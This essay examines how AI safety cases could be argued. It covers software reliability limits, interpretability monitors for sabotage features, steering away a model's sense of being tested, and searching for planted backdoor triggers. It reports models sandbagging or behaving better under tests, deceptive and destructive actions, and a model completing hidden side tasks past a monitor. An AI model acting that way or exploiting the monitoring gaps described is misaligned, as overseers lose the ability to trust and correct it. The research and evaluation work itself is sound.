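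Two papers from 1993 set out the problem for software. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what a clean record should lead us to expect. If we start with no strong view about the failure rate and see t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

After a year of testing without a failure, the chance of another year without one is one half, and the chance of another billion hours is about 1 in 114,000.

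A proof can give an assessor a reason for confidence before testing starts. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the software has no fault that could cause a particular failure, they can be at least 99 per cent sure that it will run for a billion hours without that failure. No feasible amount of testing could justify that confidence. But the 99 per cent is a judgement about whether the specification is right and whether the proof covers the system that will run, and nobody can measure it as accurately as a billion-hour claim requires.

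In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid the problem by combining several programs. Suppose two teams each write a program that fails in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. If even one failure in a thousand is shared, both fail together once in a hundred million hours, which is too often. Checking that shared failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as checking the combined system directly.

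Older industries try not to depend on testing alone, or on one piece of software. DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, treats testing as only part of verification. Designers of a nuclear reactor can back up the shutdown software with a simpler system that contains no software, so each needs to be only modestly reliable. They also keep collecting operating data, which can reveal a mistake in the original argument.

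Language models accumulate operating history much faster than aircraft do, since a popular chatbot may handle a billion prompts in a day. But their failures can be harder to count than plane crashes, because a model might subtly falsify a research result without anyone noticing. Companies also replace their models within months, so much of the record describes systems no longer in use.

### A 2024 plan to rely on a model's internals

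In 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by acting on their own. The sketches were hypothetical examples rather than company policy. They addressed the risk of a model sabotaging the people overseeing it, including by behaving well only during tests.

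One sketch relied on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers would use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to find features associated with deception and harmful plans, then monitor those features whenever the model ran. The central claim was that the model could not carry out serious sabotage without setting off the monitor. If the most worrying features activated more than a handful of times in deployment, Anthropic would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

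To support that claim, researchers would train "model organisms", models deliberately made to misbehave, then switch off the suspicious features and check that the misbehaviour stopped. They would also change features to raise a model's confidence that it was being tested, or that nobody was watching, and see whether its behaviour changed. To keep the features trustworthy, developers would never use them as a training target.

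These experiments could show that particular features were necessary for sabotage in the model organisms. The safety case needed a much stronger claim, that *every* way the real model might commit sabotage would involve a monitored feature. GPT-2's backup name movers show that a network can have another route to the same behaviour, and a capable model might have many.

The rarest features are also hard to find. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, generally learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs. A feature for carrying out a harmful plan should almost never be active in ordinary use, so researchers would have to find unusual inputs that activate it.

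The monitor would also need an extremely low false alarm rate. If a feature were wrongly active on one prompt in a million, a service with a billion prompts a day would have 1,000 false alarms daily. Under the rule about a handful of activations, Anthropic would have to withdraw a harmless model on its first day.

Grosse acknowledged several of these difficulties, including that model organisms might not resemble models that became misaligned naturally. Grosse also concluded that none of the document's three sketches fully addressed the risk of sabotage. One of the other two sketches relied on limiting what a misaligned model could do, and the other relied on checking whether training rewarded deception.

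### From one decisive test to many partial ones

Anthropic first wrote an argument of this kind about its real models in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. The report avoided the term "safety case" because it estimated the risk rather than arguing that the risk was below a limit set in advance. An internal team and the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the report and endorsed its overall assessment, but both doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

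Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explained that current models did not fit well with the traditional approach of relying on three separate pillars: that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, that it has no dangerous goals, and that outside controls would stop it. Without monitoring, current models could already do some alarming things, so a lack of capability was no longer enough. The team instead assessed nine possible routes to catastrophe, using whatever evidence applied to each. The exercise took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

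Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, shows how small a part evidence from a model's internals plays in a safety case. Anthropic based its case on experience with earlier models, a broad assessment of behaviour, limits on the model's ability to hide its goals, and the safeguards around the model. It explicitly declined to reach a verdict from internals alone, comparing interpretability to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people.

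Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining the model. Anthropic thought the researchers would probably have found any dangerous goals that were active in many situations, but probably not a problem that appeared only in contexts they hadn't studied.

A search that finds nothing counts as evidence only if there is reason to think it would have found a problem if one existed. AISI makes the same point about red teams, groups that try to break a system's safeguards. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on models with known problems. One automated method identified 7 of 10 unusual behaviours that researchers had created with special instructions. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

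These results are encouraging, but the samples are tiny. Even if the ten behaviours were a random sample, the miss rate could be as high as about 61 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For three successes out of three, it could be as high as 63 per cent. The saboteurs also had not been trained specifically to hide what they were doing. Researchers worked hard to hide the problem in only one of the major exercises, and that exercise used a much weaker model.

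### Turning down a model's sense of being tested

A model that recognises when it is being tested might behave better in tests than in real use. Researchers now study this possibility by intervening on the model's internals and measuring how it behaves.

The usual tool is a steering vector. Researchers can make one associated with tests by averaging a layer's activations over descriptions of tests and subtracting the average over descriptions of ordinary situations. Subtracting a multiple of this vector from the residual stream while the model runs should make the model less likely to treat its situation as a test. Researchers then compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the change.

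Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 both ways. It judged that recognising tests moderately affected the model's behaviour, mainly how readily it cooperated with misuse. It considered the risk of misleading results adequately managed for that model, based on these comparisons, improved tests and data from real use. Later in 2026, it found that suppressing test-related representations in Claude Mythos Preview increased deceptive behaviour more than it did in the company's other recent models.

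If a model behaves worse when steering suppresses its representation of being tested, it may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, or the steering may have disrupted it in some other way. Adding a random vector of the same size instead helps distinguish these explanations. If steering makes no difference, the steering vector may have missed part of how the model represents tests.

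A model's internals can also help explain behaviour researchers have already seen. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview work, lists features for "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and guilt over wrongdoing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. This affects the fix, since a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs different training from one that doesn't recognise the rule. But finding a feature active doesn't show that it influenced the action.

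By November 2026, Anthropic was scoring evaluation awareness directly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means internal signs of awareness are connected to a specific choice the model made.

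| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is a good one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the transcripts where awareness shapes its choices and in 3 per cent of the others. With awareness in 43 per cent of transcripts, the audit's average is 2.1 per cent. If the scenarios are otherwise similar, 3 per cent is a better guess for real use. If the two rates are equal, the average needs no correction. The 43 per cent figure can't tell us which case we are in.

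Anthropic cited models' behaviour when it raised its assessment of alignment risk in 2026. Its *Risk Report* of August 2026 presented an argument with eight main claims, and listed among its limitations that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. In September, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophic harm as "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

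### What safety engineers and reviewers ask for

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that many AI safety cases start too late. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now develop them from the start of a system's design until its retirement. Much of the work on frontier AI instead assesses whether a finished model is safe to deploy. The paper compares this with aerospace, where a plane is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing.

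They also criticise a safety case template that connects a claim about cyberattacks directly to evidence, with no argument between them. This omission makes it easy to treat a test result as more general than it is. Their wider concern is "paper safety", in which people use a document to approve a decision they have already made.

Developers could apply this criticism to interpretability by saving snapshots of the model throughout training, removing dangerous material from the training data, or choosing an architecture whose reasoning is easier to monitor. ARC's plan to build an explanation alongside training fits this approach better than an audit of the finished model does. But the comparison with aerospace is limited, because an aircraft designer usually knows why a component should work, while a developer can document every decision in training a language model and still not know what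 the model learned.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether the people making the decision understand the safety case. Writing a good safety case used to be some evidence of understanding. Now an AI system can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through, and commercial pressure leaves reviewers less time to question it.

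One proposal adds two documents to the safety case. The Understanding Basis explains why the safety argument holds together, how it connects to facts, how it fits with outside knowledge, and which simplifications are close enough to the truth. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker must show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They must also say what they don't understand and whether it matters.

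It would be useful for a safety case to address the simplifications made in a formal proof. Murray's altered image classifiers showed that ignoring rounding can be accurate enough for a network from a trusted team but dangerous for one from an unknown supplier.

Requiring decision-makers to understand the evidence could also conflict with the most ambitious plans for automated proof. A decision-maker can't follow 180 million lines of proof, or an explanation as large as the network. Barrett and colleagues allow decision-makers to rely on others when that reliance is justified, so a decision-maker could instead understand the theorem, the proof checker and the assumptions. This approach would be harder with a mechanistic estimate, because no checker certifies that the estimator has found all the relevant structure.

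Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Working through the example led them to change the system, the decision and the safety argument. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so it is unclear how well the tests would identify someone who had only learned the right answers.

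### The pragmatic view

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think interpretability offered a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will reliably detect deception in a superintelligent system. Researchers can miss features or misinterpret them, and can't easily tell how much of a model they have understood. Signs of deception could be strong evidence that something is wrong, but researchers might find none simply because they searched poorly.

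People often turn to interpretability because a deceptive model could fake its behaviour. Nanda objects that they hold behavioural tests to a high standard but not interpretability. It is better to ask whether examining a model's internals catches some problems that other methods miss.

A mediocre method can be worth having if its mistakes differ even partly from those of the other methods. Suppose a behavioural audit misses 20 per cent of deceptive models and an internal audit misses 50 per cent. If their errors are independent, 10 per cent of deceptive models get past both. If the internal audit instead misses 80 per cent of the models that the behavioural audit missed, 16 per cent get past both, which is still fewer than with the behavioural audit alone.

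A simple probe also takes little compute, so it could check every conversation for signs of a known problem and pass suspicious ones to a slower system that reads the model's written reasoning. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering proved more effective than complex methods. Nanda's team now chooses tasks that can show whether a method is useful on today's models, without waiting for a complete account of how those models work.

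Critics can accept all this and still say that the evidence falls far short of what the highest-stakes decisions need. Reducing a miss rate from 20 to 16 per cent is worthwhile, but nobody would license a nuclear reactor on those figures. Butler and Finelli's argument also applies. To claim a very low combined miss rate, auditors would have to show that the methods rarely fail together, and they have only a few model organisms to check this on. The methods could fail together if a model capable enough to fool behavioural tests is also unusually hard to interpret.

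Some researchers conclude that advanced AI will need proofs. AISI notes that most frontier developers don't use proof-based methods and that it is unclear whether these methods can scale to frontier models. Demanding higher reliability is reasonable, but it doesn't make a proof available. Nanda acknowledges that if safeguards remain unreliable, people must avoid building superintelligence, use weaker AI systems to help find better methods, or accept the risk. The pragmatic view is a good guide to which evidence to collect, but anyone who adopts it must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

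### Could anyone show that a model has no hidden trigger?

A safety case might claim that a model has no hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Such a trigger could be a secret phrase that makes a model that writes software insert a security flaw. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it expected backdoors planted through training data to be especially difficult to catch.

A proof needs a precisely stated claim. Let D be a set of prompts and H a program that checks code for security flaws. The claim is then that H finds no flaw in the model's answer to any prompt in D.

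Brute force can prove a very narrow version of the claim. If the model always chooses its most likely next token, each prompt has one answer. With 100 coding prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, testing every token in front of every prompt takes 5 million runs. If H never finds a flaw, no one-token trigger at the start of those prompts can produce a flaw that H recognises. This holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the auditors ran the test.

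Two-token triggers would require 250 billion runs. Five-token triggers would require about 3 × 10²⁵, so the auditors would need a solver or a compact proof that could rule out many phrases at once. No existing method can do this for a large language model. The result would also cover only 100 prompts and only flaws that H can recognise. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for some restricted kinds of network, a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no efficient method would find.

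An intervention study could cover longer triggers and a wider range of flaws. One team would plant a different trigger in each of 30 copies of the model, and another team would look for the triggers without knowing what they were. If the second team found all 30, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate would be about 10 per cent.

The second team would then examine the real model. Suppose the auditors initially thought there was a 1 per cent chance that it had a trigger. If the search has a 10 per cent miss rate and finds nothing, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. If there is also a one-in-five chance that a real attacker would use a technique unlike any of the 30, which the search would always miss, it falls only to about 0.28 per cent. Even a search that never missed a familiar trigger would leave it at about 0.2 per cent. The auditors would therefore learn more by inventing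 new kinds of triggers than by planting more of the same kind.

Interventions are much better at confirming a trigger than at ruling one out. If the auditors find a suspicious phrase, they can remove it to see whether the flaws disappear, then patch in the activations it produces to see whether the flaws return. But finding a feature for insecure code would prove little by itself. Any good programming model has to recognise insecure code, so the auditors would need to find out what makes this one write it.

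A mechanistic estimate could account for triggers that nobody had thought to test, if the estimator detected the mechanism. But the usual measure, how often the model will cause harm on ordinary inputs, is the wrong one for such triggers. If a trigger consists of five particular tokens, the chance that five random tokens match it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. An accurate estimate of that chance would make the model look extremely safe, even though anyone who knew the phrase could trigger the harm whenever they liked.

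Researchers would instead have to use the estimator to check whether *any* short phrase greatly increases the chance of a flaw. This is a search for the worst case, which is closer to verification. Nobody has shown that ARC's methods can do this for a trained language model.

Even together, these methods could miss some triggers. The proof would cover only short phrases, and the intervention study would cover only triggers similar to the planted ones, so an attacker could evade both with a long, unfamiliar trigger. If the estimator also missed that trigger's mechanism, all three results would be reassuring, and multiplying their error rates would make the model look far safer than it was.

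A safety case can depend less on this claim by adding others. The developer could control who adds training data, restrict the model's access to important systems, and have people and other models review its code. Engineers can test the review by planting flaws in the code and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Anthropic ran a related test on Claude Opus 4.6, instructing it to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main job. The model succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could see its reasoning. Anthropic reasoned that a model with a persistent hidden goal and similar skill would almost certainly get caught, because it would have to avoid detection repeatedly. But 18 per cent is a high success rate for a hidden trigger, because its owner may need it to work only once.
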